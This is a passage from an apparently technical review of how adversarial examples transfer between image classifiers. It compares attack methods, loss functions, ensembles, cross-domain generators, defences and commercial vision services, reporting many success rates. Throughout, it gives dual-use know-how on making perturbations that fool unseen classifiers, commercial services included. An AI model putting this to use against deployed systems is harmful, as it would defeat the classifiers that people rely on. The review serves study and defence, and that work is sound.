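L2T learns, step by step, which combination of image transformations to apply before it computes the gradient, and OPS combines transformations with random perturbations. How much architecture appears to matter depends on the attack. Iterated FGSM's success rate is almost five times as high on VGG-16 as on ViT, but with OPS the two rates are about eight percentage points apart. Under iterated FGSM, the convolutional Inception-v3 is barely easier to fool than Swin, a transformer, so the victims do not split neatly into two groups by architecture.

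For examples made on a vision transformer, the benchmark tests only attacks designed for transformers, so it doesn't allow a like-for-like comparison of the two directions, but it does allow a comparison of victims. ATT, an attack that rescales the gradients in each layer and discards some patches, fools the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 79.7 and 61.1 per cent of images. Its rates on two other transformers, Swin and PiT, are 81.6 and 68.3 per cent, only slightly higher on average. ATA, which perturbs the patches and pixels that the source's attention singles out, works far better on VGG-16, an old convolutional network, than on Swin, with rates of 87.0 and 8.4 per cent.

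### How much of a barrier is architecture?

Models with different architectures usually differ in other ways too, such as training, and Mahmood and colleagues' matrix helps to separate these effects. BiT-50 and ResNet-50 are both convolutional networks of the ResNet family, but BiT-50's examples fool ResNet-50 on only 24.7 per cent of images, whereas those from the transformer ViT-B-16 fool it on 44.0 per cent. If architecture were the main obstacle to transfer, BiT-50's examples should fool ResNet-50 more often than ViT-B-16's do. BiT-50's examples do little better against BiT-152, a larger network of the same type, fooling it on 24.9 per cent of images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ResNets were also Big Transfer (BiT) models, so the near-zero transfer rates they measured from ResNets to transformers may partly reflect the weakness of BiT models as sources, rather than the difference in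 architecture.

Mahmood and colleagues also compared image sizes, using two versions of ViT-L-16, one for images 224 pixels wide and one for images 512 pixels wide. Although the two share an architecture, examples made against the 224-pixel version fooled the 512-pixel version on only 64.5 per cent of images, and transfer in the other direction was 43.4 per cent. Examples made against the 512-pixel version fooled ViT-B-16, a transformer that takes the smaller images, on 28.0 per cent of images and ResNet-50 on 28.4 per cent, so they transferred no better to another transformer than to ResNet-50. Resizing the examples after they were made may explain this.

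A low transfer rate between two networks could mean that they have few adversarial examples in common, or that attacks on one network seldom find the examples they share. An experiment by Mahmood and colleagues helps to decide between these explanations. They defended ImageNet classification with two networks, the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 and BiT-152, and picked one at random to classify each image. Examples made on the transformer alone fooled BiT-152 on 26.3 per cent of images, and examples made on BiT-152 alone fooled the transformer on 13.5 per cent. They then computed perturbations from the gradients of both networks at once, weighting the transformer's gradient by a map of its attention. At the same budget, these succeeded against the randomly chosen network 91.8 per cent of the time on average, which is possible only if at least 83 per cent of the perturbed images fool both networks.

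These two architectures therefore share adversarial examples for most images within 16/255, but the search fails when it follows only one network's gradient. That would also explain the benchmark's results, where the victims stayed the same and a better attack on ResNet-50 raised the rate on ViT from 7.5 to 90.6 per cent. Neither result is much evidence about small budgets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found almost no transfer at one grey level, but nobody in these studies ran a joint attack at that budget. The two architectures may share far fewer adversarial examples there.

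## Do they transfer between models trained on different data or by different methods?

### Two halves of one dataset

Most of the models compared so far learned from the same images, so their shared errors might come from quirks of that training set. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting MNIST's training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks on the first half, one with two hidden layers of 100 units each and one with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They trained a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first, on the second half. Each of the three misclassified about 2 per cent of the unaltered test images.

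The researchers then searched for the smallest perturbations that would make each network misclassify every test image. Those made on the first-half network with 100-unit layers caused its second-half counterpart to misclassify 5.9 per cent of images, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of about the same size. The researchers also scaled up each perturbation, without changing its direction, until its standard deviation was 0.1, about two-thirds more than before. The table shows the percentage of images that the victim then misclassified for each pairing of networks trained on different halves.

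| Source | Victim | Smallest perturbation | Lengthened to 0.1 | Noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, 100-100 | Second half, 100-100 | 5.9 | 43 | 2.7 |
| Second half, 100-100 | First half, 100-100 | 8.2 | 27 | 2.6 |
| First half, 123-456 | Second half, 100-100 | 5.1 | 22 | 2.7 |
| Second half, 100-100 | First half, 123-456 | 8.2 | 50 | 2.8 |

The lengthened perturbations give the stronger evidence. The original method searches for the smallest change that fools the source, so each example lies only just beyond the source's decision boundary. If the victim's boundary is slightly further out, the example fails even when its perturbation points in a direction that would fool both models. The 5.9 per cent error rate could therefore mean that most perturbations point the wrong way or that they merely stop too soon. Lengthening them tests their direction, though it could also cause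 errors by damaging the image more. Such damage probably isn't the main cause, because enlarging the noise in the control raised the victim's error only from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent. Enlarging the borrowed perturbations raised it from 5.9 to 43 per cent, so their direction must account for about 40 of those 43 points.

Lengthening the perturbations also changes how much the training data appear to matter. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the first-half network with 100-unit layers was fooled by 96 per cent of the examples from the other network trained on its own half, but by only 27 per cent of those from the second-half network. With the smallest perturbations, the rates were 6.25 and 8.2 per cent, so sharing a training set seemed to make no difference. Adversarial examples can transfer between models that share no training images, but sharing them helps a great deal, at least in small networks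 of this kind.

Both halves of the training data contain handwritten digits from the same collection, sorted into the same ten classes. The experiment is evidence against memorised quirks of the data being the main cause of transfer, but it doesn't test models trained on different kinds of image.

### From X-rays to photographs, and from photographs to aircraft

Naseer, Khan and colleagues tested a much larger change of data in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). Their source model was ChexNet, which classifies chest X-rays, and their target models were three ImageNet classifiers. Their attack, CDA, trains a generator network to produce the perturbations. The generator learns to make ChexNet's score for its original prediction lower on the perturbed image than on the unaltered one, while ChexNet's parameters stay fixed. Once trained, the generator can perturb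 any image in a single pass.

Naseer and colleagues trained separate generators on X-rays, paintings and comics, always with ChexNet as the source model, and then ran each generator on ImageNet photographs. The table shows the fooling rate in per cent at a perturbation budget of 10/255.

| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
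| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 |

When both the source model and the generator's images were medical, the attack beat noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by only about 4 on the other two networks. ResNet-50's accuracy on the photographs was 67.7 per cent under the attack, compared with 70.7 per cent under noise. With comics, the margin over noise grew to between 15 and 25 points. These margins may overstate the attack's advantage, because a generator can push nearly every pixel value close to the limit, whereas Gaussian noise leaves many values almost unchanged. Two perturbations with the same L∞ budget can therefore differ in L2 length.

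The paper's abstract reports a success rate of about 99 per cent at this budget, roughly double the best figure in the table. That rate must come from an easier setting, probably one in which the generator was trained on paintings or comics to attack a network already trained on ImageNet. The claim that perturbations cross domains can therefore mean that only the generator's training images were unrelated to the victim's task, or that the source model was unrelated to it too. Transfer is much harder in the second case.

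In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) went in the other direction, training their generators with only ImageNet images and classifiers, then attacking classifiers for seven other datasets. They reasoned that a network's last layer is specific to its own classes, while its middle layers respond to more general patterns that networks for other tasks may share. They therefore trained the generator using the source classifier's middle-layer responses instead of its prediction, making the response to the perturbed image as different as possible from the response to the original, as measured by cosine similarity.

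Datasets also differ in brightness and contrast. Pixel values in ImageNet vary about twice as much as those in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. One version of the attack imitates such differences by randomly shifting and rescaling the pixel values of the training images before the source model processes them. The table gives the victims' percentage accuracy before and after attacks that use VGG-16 as the source and a budget of 10/255. The ImageNet row averages six networks other than the source, and the rows for birds, cars and aircraft average three networks each.

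| Victim's task | Unaltered images | PGD | Generator with random rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.8 | 45.2 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3 | 48.0 | 20.8 |
| STL-10 | 77.6 | 74.3 | 67.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0 | 94.7 | 88.0 |
| Bird species | 86.9 | 80.3 | 42.5 |
| Car models | 93.6 | 88.9 | 48.9 |
| Aircraft models | 92.1 | 83.7 | 38.2 |

PGD, which attacks the source model's prediction, loses most of its effect on most of these tasks, while the generator remains much more effective. The generator lowers accuracy by 54 points on aircraft and 53 on CIFAR-100, as much as it does on other ImageNet networks. Similarity of subject is a poor guide overall to how much accuracy falls. House numbers are the hardest to disturb, as expected given how little they resemble ImageNet's photographs. But CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both sort everyday animals and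 vehicles into ten classes, and accuracy falls by 41 points on the first and 10 on the second.

These results have no noise control, and the victim models may also have been pretrained on ImageNet. Developers often build a classifier for birds or cars by fine-tuning a network already trained on ImageNet. If these models were built that way, they inherited some of the patterns the attack was designed to disrupt, and their training data differed less from ImageNet than the dataset names suggest.

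For single-attempt attacks on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, the choice of source network made more difference than the new methods introduced between 2022 and 2025. *NAT* (2025), whose generators attack individual neurons of the source, reduces average accuracy on the three tasks from 90.8 to 40.9 per cent, compared with 70.7 for CDA and 50.9 for the plain version of Zhang and colleagues' attack. Zhang and colleagues had already reached 40.7 per cent in 2022, using VGG-16 as the source and a version of their attack that concentrates on the parts of the image to which the source responds most. With DenseNet-169 as the source, the same version reduced accuracy to 20.8 per cent. *NAT* also reports 18.0 per cent accuracy with ten queries to the victim and 12.4 with forty, but ordinary transfer tests don't allow repeated attempts.

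### Victims trained to resist attack

Two models can also learn from the same images by different methods. In experiments from December 2025, Awad and colleagues used two versions of each of the eight victim architectures, one trained in the usual way and one adversarially trained. The comparison below averages their results for four ordinarily trained source models at 16/255.

| Victim's training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under transferred attack | Drop |
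|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3 | 32.9 | 45.4 |
| Adversarial | 64.3 | 48.1 | 16.2 |

Adversarial training lowered the victim models' accuracy on unaltered images by 14 points but reduced the damage from transferred examples by almost two-thirds. The developers had limited perturbations during training to 2/255, an eighth of the budget used in the test.

These adversarially trained networks still have many adversarial examples. White-box PGD with a budget of 5/255 cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained DenseNet-201 to 9.7 per cent, while examples transferred from an ordinary DenseNet-121 at more than three times that budget left it at 46.6 per cent. Adversarial training evidently left the network with fewer weaknesses in common with ordinary networks, but did not remove its weaknesses. Adversarially trained networks also share weaknesses with one another, since examples computed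 on one group of them lowered the accuracy of these victims by an average of 51 points.

An earlier competition tested a wider range of defences against attacks whose designers had not seen those defences. Google Brain organised it in 2017, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. In the final round, the organisers ran 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks against 107 defences on 5,000 secret images, with perturbation budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. Contestants had to submit programs, so nobody could adjust an attack after seeing how a defence responded.

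The winning untargeted attack caused errors 78.2 per cent of the time, averaged over all defences, compared with 34.6 per cent for plain FGSM. It succeeded on only 13.6 per cent of images against the defence that resisted it best. The winning defence, which used a separate network to remove perturbations before classifying the image, classified 95.3 per cent of adversarial images correctly overall, but the most effective single attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8 per cent. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6 per cent, ranked only 24th on average accuracy. A low average transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because one well-matched attack may be enough to defeat it.

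Some of these matches may not have involved transfer. The winning attack computed its perturbations from eight publicly available networks at once. One was an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on adversarial examples from several other models, and the organisers described their baseline defence the same way. If the two were the same trained network, the attack had white-box access to the baseline, and its success there is little evidence of transfer between independently trained models. Any defences that contestants built on other public networks would have had the same problem.

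A victim's training can differ in ways unrelated to defence. Self-supervised networks learn from images without class labels, for example by recognising that two crops come from the same photograph, and image-text models learn to match photographs with captions. Awad and colleagues compared only ordinary and adversarial training, so their rates cannot be applied to either kind of network. The cross-domain experiments give some reason to expect transfer, because the attacker in them never used the victim's list of classes. But those victims were still trained on labelled images, and the large effect of adversarial training shows that training method can matter more than architecture.

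### Commercial services with unknown models

Commercial image services can combine all of these differences, and the attacker doesn't know which ones apply. In Papernot and colleagues' early demonstration on Amazon's and Google's services, the attackers had the advantage of choosing the training data. Liu and colleagues did not have this advantage when they tested Clarifai, a company whose classifier was trained on data unknown to them and returned labels that did not match ImageNet's.

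They submitted 100 unaltered photographs, all of which Clarifai labelled correctly in their judgement, and then 400 adversarial versions. Half of these came from VGG-16 and half from an ensemble, meaning that the researchers computed each perturbation on four networks together. Most of the untargeted examples succeeded with either source. The targeted examples could be scored in two ways:

| Source of the targeted examples | Labels irrelevant to the true class | Labels close to the target class |
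|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Ensemble of four networks | 76% | 18% |

The 18 per cent is stronger evidence of transfer than the 76 per cent, because distortion alone can cause errors but would seldom produce a particular wrong answer. The perturbations were large, and the researchers did not test Clarifai on images with random noise for comparison. On their own five networks, Gaussian noise of comparable size left accuracy above 66 per cent, so distortion alone could have caused a fair number of the errors. When the researchers perturbed a photograph of rose hips towards "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". For a pug perturbed towards "sea lion", it returned "sea seal" and "ocean". Clarifai used its own vocabulary, so the percentages rest on subjective judgements of whether its answers were close enough, for 100 images per source.

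Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran a much larger test on the services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. They started from 200 images for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces by gender. They combined different source architectures, depths, training methods and attacks into 180 settings, which produced 36,000 adversarial examples per task.

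The services' answers were hard to score. A laboratory classifier picks one class from a list the researchers know, whereas these services return several labels from a much longer list, each with its own confidence. For a photograph of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports" at 91.7 per cent, "Sphere" at 86.7 and "Baseball" at 78.9. None of these is wrong, but a test that used only the top label would count the photograph as misclassified before anyone had altered it. Mao and colleagues therefore had to adapt the usual success measures to multiple answers and mismatched labels.

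They found that transfer attacks performed poorly on average, although every kind they tried, including targeted attacks, had a success rate significantly above zero. They also confirmed some laboratory findings: untargeted methods transferred better than targeted ones, and one-step attacks such as FGSM transferred better than iterative ones. Their nine attacks did not include the later iterative methods that add momentum or transform the image, so the second finding applies only to plain iterative attacks.

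Other laboratory findings did not hold against the commercial services. Earlier experiments had favoured VGG networks as sources, but no architecture consistently did best against these services. Simpler sources had also seemed preferable, yet among the ResNets, a network of suitable depth could beat both shallower and deeper ones. Examples that the source misclassified by a wide margin in its raw scores often transferred no better than others. The gap between the probabilities computed from those scores predicted success more accurately.

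Transfer to the commercial services depended far more on a perturbation's L2 norm than on its L∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel. Among perturbations with the same L∞ norm, those with a larger L2 norm transferred better, and perturbations with a large L∞ norm but a small L2 norm could transfer poorly. Most transfer rates reported for ImageNet models come with only an L∞ budget, so two attacks with the same stated budget may perform differently on a commercial service because of an unreported difference in L2 norm.

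These disagreements may have causes besides the services' complexity. For object recognition, Mao and colleagues trained their source models to distinguish just ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 images each. When they started with a network pretrained on all of ImageNet, they retrained only its last layer. This setup is realistic for an attacker with few resources, but some of the weak transfer may come from weak source models. The measurements show that a laboratory ranking of sources can fail to hold for a service, but they don't show which difference between the two settings is responsible.

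### Human viewers

By definition, a person should still classify an adversarial example correctly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether this remains true when people have little time to look. They adapted methods for transferring examples from known models to unknown ones to match the first stages of human visual processing. Images that transferred strongly between computer vision models also influenced the choices of human observers under time pressure.

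Influencing people's choices is a much weaker effect than the near-total failures that PGD can cause in a network. Someone glancing at an ambiguous picture may lean towards the wrong answer without being reliably fooled, and the finding does not extend to people who can look for as long as they like. The researchers also designed the perturbations with human vision in mind, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often an ordinary PGD example would affect a person. It does make it less plausible that perturbations transfer only by exploiting peculiarities of artificial networks, since some seem to contain patterns that a hurried viewer also takes as evidence for the wrong class.

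## Why do targeted examples transfer less often?

Liu and colleagues measured the gap most directly in 2016 by running both kinds of attack on the same 100 photographs and the same five ImageNet networks. They chose each target class by hand so that it had little to do with the photograph, for example "hamster" for a picture of broccoli. The perturbations for both attacks had a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Untargeted examples fooled another network in 61 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of networks. Targeted examples always reached the target class on the source model, but did so on another network in only 0 to 4 per cent of cases. Averaged over the 20 pairs, the transfer rates were 80 per cent for untargeted examples and 1.6 per cent for targeted ones.

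Even 1.6 per cent is more than chance. If a victim misclassifies 80 per cent of images and spreads its errors evenly over the 999 wrong classes, it will assign about 0.08 per cent of images to the target class. Gaussian noise never produced the target class on any of the five networks. The perturbations therefore pushed other networks towards the target, but seldom far enough. The highest rate for any pair rises only to 11 per cent when the target need only be among the victim's five most probable classes.

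### One region instead of any other

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model assigns the image to any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to make it choose one particular class. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) points out that an untargeted attack is in effect a targeted attack on whichever class is easiest to reach.

Liu and colleagues mapped these regions around a photograph of an anemone fish. They recorded each network's prediction at every point on a flat slice through the space of possible images. One axis of the slice was VGG-16's gradient, and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. ResNet-50 predicted 9 different classes across the slice, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 predicted 10, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet predicted 21. For every network, at least 979 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes did not appear.

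This helps explain why targeted attacks that take a single gradient step usually fail even on the source model, however long the step. Such an attack can only reach points along one line, and the line rarely passes through the target region. It explains much less about transfer, because an attack with many steps can leave the slice. Liu and colleagues' iterative attack found the target region on the source model for all 100 photographs, but the victim model assigned the same points to other classes.

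A second slice shows how this can happen. For one axis, the researchers used the direction of a targeted perturbation computed for the same photograph against every network except ResNet-101. The target-class regions of these four source networks lined up well. ResNet-101's target-class region had nearly the same centre but was much smaller, so a point inside the other four could easily miss it. In the first slice, by contrast, the boundaries around the correct class nearly coincided for all five networks, although only VGG-16 had determined the gradient direction. The overlap among the four source networks is weak evidence, since the attack had searched for a point that all four would assign to the target class. Both slices come from one photograph, so they illustrate the explanation but don't show how often it holds.

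### Attacking several networks together

If the target regions of different networks overlap only in part, an attacker should do better by aiming for a point inside several of them. Liu and colleagues did this by computing each perturbation on an ensemble of source models:

minimise over x′: −log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t | x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here pᵢ(t | x′) is the probability that source model i assigns to the target class t, and the weights αᵢ sum to one. d measures the distortion, and λ sets the weight of the distortion penalty. The researchers gave four networks equal weight and used the fifth as the victim. They set λ to zero, so only the step size and the limit of 100 steps kept the perturbations small.

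The table compares this attack with attacks from a single source. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of images that the victim assigned to the target class, and the last gives the victim's error rate under the untargeted version of the ensemble attack. The number in each heading is the approximate distortion.

| Victim | Targeted, one source (23) | Targeted, one source (31) | Targeted, four sources (30) | Untargeted, four sources (17) |
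|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 38 | 100 |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 43 | 99 |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3 | 0–2 | 46 | 98 |
| VGG-16 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 24 | 94 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 0–1 | 11 | 95 |

The extra distortion in the targeted ensemble examples can't explain their success, since single-source examples did no better at a distortion of 31 than at 23. But the ensemble success rates would probably be lower under today's usual budget of 16/255, which allows much less distortion. The untargeted ensemble examples reduced the victim's accuracy to between 0 and 6 per cent with much less distortion than the targeted ones.

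The ensemble attack worked best on the ResNets, perhaps because two of the four source networks were also ResNets when the victim was one. The target class was among the victim's five most probable classes for 86 to 88 per cent of images on the ResNets, but only 32 per cent on GoogLeNet. About three-quarters of the examples that failed on the ResNets therefore still put the target class in the top five.

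### The loss function and the number of steps

Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks used cross-entropy, which turns out to be a poor loss for this purpose. A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities, with pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A targeted attack lowers the loss −log pₜ, whose slope with respect to the target's logit is

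∂L/∂zₜ = pₜ − 1

In a targeted attack using cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the target class's logit is −0.5 when the source model gives that class a probability of 0.5, but only −0.01 when the probability reaches 0.99. The slopes for the other classes equal their own probabilities, which also shrink towards zero. *S⁴ST* (2024) shows that the whole gradient therefore fades. The attack stops making progress once the source model is confident, even if another network would need a much stronger perturbation. In an untargeted attack, by contrast, the slope with respect to the correct class's logit is p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability of the correct class, so its magnitude grows as p_y falls.

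*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, L = −zₜ, whose slope is −1 at every step, and ran the attack for up to 300 steps. Most earlier targeted attacks had stopped after 20 or fewer. The paper used 1,000 ImageNet-style images with assigned target classes and a budget of 16/255. It combined each loss with momentum, DI's random resizing and a method that smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. The table gives the percentage of images that the victim assigned to the target class.

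| Source → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 43.7 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 11.2 |
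| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

With ResNet-50 as the source, the two losses' success rates differ by at most seven percentage points after 20 steps, but after 300 steps the logit loss succeeds about twice as often. Earlier researchers therefore underestimated targeted transfer partly because they stopped their attacks too soon. The choice of networks matters at least as much as the loss, since the same 300-step attack succeeds on 72.5 per cent of images for one pair of networks and 2.9 per cent for another.

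*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked 50 examples step by step on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the gap between the target class's logit and the other logits grew quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off. Under the logit loss, it kept growing, and the examples transferred to VGG-16 much more often. However, the logit loss also raised the logits of other wrong classes, and because it has no lower limit, it can outweigh any term added to it. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) introduced SU, which adds a term rewarding similar features in the whole image and in a random crop of it. That term is bounded, and it contributed little when combined with the logit loss.

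A fading gradient can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao, Liu and Larson's attacks use only the gradient's sign, so each step is equally long however small the gradient becomes. Cross-entropy also affects the direction of each step. Part of the step goes towards lowering the logits of the target's strongest rival classes in the source model, and the victim model's strongest rivals may be different. Zhao, Liu and Larson's results for two other losses fit this account. Carlini and Wagner's loss lowers other classes' logits as well as raising the target's, and it consistently transferred worse than the logit loss. Po+Trip makes the gradient grow as the attack proceeds, yet its success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 reached only 54.7 per cent.

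A fading gradient does not prevent transfer in untargeted attacks either, where any wrong class counts as success. For these attacks, Liu and colleagues maximised log(1 − p_y), whose slope with respect to the correct class's logit is −p_y. This slope also fades as the attack succeeds, yet the resulting examples fooled other networks in 61 to 95 per cent of cases.

The choice of loss matters little when some source models have architectures similar to the victim's. Zhao, Liu and Larson tested six networks, all ResNets or members of the Inception family, by attacking five of them together and using the sixth as the victim. After 100 steps, the average success rate was 87.7 per cent with cross-entropy and 88.1 per cent with the logit loss. When no source had an architecture like the victim's, the logit loss again performed much better.

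The researchers tested 100 images, perturbed using four different networks, on Google Cloud Vision. Switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss increased the number of images given the target label from 7 to 18. With either loss, the service still returned the correct label for 49 images and stopped returning it for the other 51. With the logit loss, at least 33 of those 51 images did not receive the target label either.

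### Training a generator for each target class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, attributed the low transfer rates to attacks' reliance on the source model's class boundaries, which differ between networks. They trained a separate generator network for each target class, using 1,300 photographs of that class and 50,000 other images. The generator learned to perturb the other images so that the source model's outputs for them matched the distribution of its outputs for the target photographs. The training loss also compared the similarities between images within each batch, to match the finer structure of the two sets.

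With ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255, the method caused DenseNet-121 to assign 81.6 per cent of the perturbed images to the target class, averaged over ten target classes. The rate was 1.4 per cent for PGD and 15.5 per cent for DI with momentum. The method also worked when the source was a self-supervised network trained without class labels, which supports the researchers' view that an attacker doesn't need class boundaries.

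But the logit attack, which does use the source model's class scores, can match these generators. The final version of Zhao, Liu and Larson's paper, from 2021, compares the two on the same ten target classes. With ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the generators succeeded slightly more often, at 79.6 per cent against 75.9 for the logit attack. With four ResNets as sources, the logit attack led by 99.4 per cent to 92.9, and halving the perturbation budget widened its lead to 92.6 against 63.2. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that the generators depend on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, which is harder with a smaller budget.

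Adversarial training blocked most targeted transfer, even when it used very small perturbations. Naseer and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 generators on other, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. At the same attack budget of 16, success fell to 4.6 per cent against a network trained with an L∞ budget of 0.5 and to 0.6 per cent against one trained with a budget of 1.

### Similar, random and least likely targets

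Some target classes are much easier to reach than others. Zhao, Liu and Larson ranked the classes by the probability the model gave them for the unaltered image, then used classes of different ranks as targets. The second-ranked class is often similar to the object in the photograph, while the thousandth is the least probable. The table gives the percentage of examples that the victim classified as the target.

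| Rank of target class | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 83.8 |
| 10th | 76.7 | 81.3 |
| 200th | 49.7 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 65.1 |
| 1,000th | 25.1 | 52.8 |

These results change the explanation based on regions, because success with cross-entropy ranges from 25.1 to 89.9 per cent even though every row requires the victim to predict one particular class. Having to hit a single region is therefore not a great obstacle when that region is the easiest to reach. Most of the difficulty comes from aiming at a class to which the model assigns a low probability. The choice of loss also matters much more for these classes. Cross-entropy does slightly better for the second-ranked class, but for the least likely class the logit loss succeeds about twice as often as cross-entropy.

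A randomly chosen target has an average rank of about 500, so a test with random targets gives a figure near the middle of the table and doesn't show the range. Liu and colleagues' hand-picked targets were probably harder than average, which would have widened the gap they measured. Results averaged over several target classes can also depend on which classes are chosen. When Naseer and colleagues went from ten target classes to a hundred, drawn from across ImageNet, the success rates of their ResNet-50 generators fell by 4 to 9 percentage points on normally trained victim models, and those of two older generator methods fell by 10 to 18 points.

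### How much of the gap remains in 2026?

The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues tests L2T, the attack that learns which image transformations to apply, in both targeted and untargeted form. Both tests use the same source model (ResNet-50), images and perturbation budget (16/255), so the results can be compared closely. The table gives success rates in per cent on four of the ordinarily trained victim models.

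| Victim | Any wrong class | Target class | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.1 | 80.5 | 14.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 90.7 | 79.4 | 11.3 |
| ViT | 63.2 | 41.5 | 21.7 |
| Swin | 86.4 | 84.3 | 2.1 |

The average gap is 12 points, compared with 78 in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The 12-point figure comes from a comparison that favours the targeted attack, which ran for 300 steps while the untargeted one ran for only 10. The two experiments also used different networks and target classes, so the figures do not isolate the effect of a better attack.

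Most other attacks in the benchmark have a much wider gap between untargeted and targeted success. The untargeted version of OPS causes errors on 98.8 per cent of images when it attacks VGG-16, but the targeted version reaches the target class on only 19.7 per cent. SU reaches it on 6.2 per cent. Everywhere Attack, which divides the image into many small regions so that the perturbation covers everything the source model attends to, averages 54 per cent over seven ordinarily trained victim models. L2T averages 78 per cent and beats it on each of the seven, although Wang, Ge and colleagues describe Everywhere Attack as the best. An attacker can also improve targeted transfer by using a different source model, such as a slightly robust one.

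Targeted success against defended models varies with the defence. L2T's targeted examples succeed on 86.8 per cent of images against HGD, a network that removes perturbations before classification, but on only 0.2 per cent against an adversarially trained victim. They never succeed against randomised smoothing, which combines predictions for many noisy copies of the image, and they succeed on less than 3 per cent of images against the two other defences. The benchmark lists OPS at 45.2 per cent against the adversarially trained victim, while no other attack in the same table exceeds 0.2 per cent. The OPS figure is close to the untargeted error rates on this victim, so it may count any error as a success.

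The gap was much wider in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' 2026 tests at the same budget, where the best averages were 71.9 per cent for untargeted attacks and 11.7 per cent for targeted ones. Differences in attacks, step counts and victim models may all contribute to the disagreement between the two groups. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests, reducing the budget to 4/255 cut untargeted transfer to about a fifth and targeted transfer to about a fortieth, so L2T's small gap at 16/255 may not hold for less visible perturbations.

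## Do aligned gradients explain transfer?

Goodfellow and colleagues extended their weighted-sum argument for adversarial examples to explain why the examples transfer. Their first premise is that neural networks behave almost linearly near an image. Engineers favour components such as the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If the loss rises almost linearly, any perturbation works if it is long enough and has a positive dot product with the loss gradient, so adversarial examples fill broad regions. The second premise is that networks trained for the same task come to resemble the linear classifier that could be learned from the same data, and that this classifier's weights vary little between training subsets. A perturbation that raises one network's loss should then raise another's.

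Two of their experiments on MNIST fit this account. In the first, they gradually increased the size of the FGSM perturbation of a handwritten 4 and recorded the scores of a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. The scores changed in straight-line segments, and the wrong predictions persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes. In the second, they averaged the predictions of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seed. The averaged predictions were wrong on 91.1 per cent of images when the perturbations were computed against all twelve networks, and on 87.9 per cent when they were computed against just one of them.

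### Do models agree on the wrong class?

If separately trained models share weights in this sense, they should also make the same mistakes. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. Softmax regression is a linear classifier, while the RBF network is far from linear because it scores a class highly only near a learned centre. When softmax regression and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3 per cent. Agreement would be 11 per cent if errors fell evenly on the nine wrong digits.

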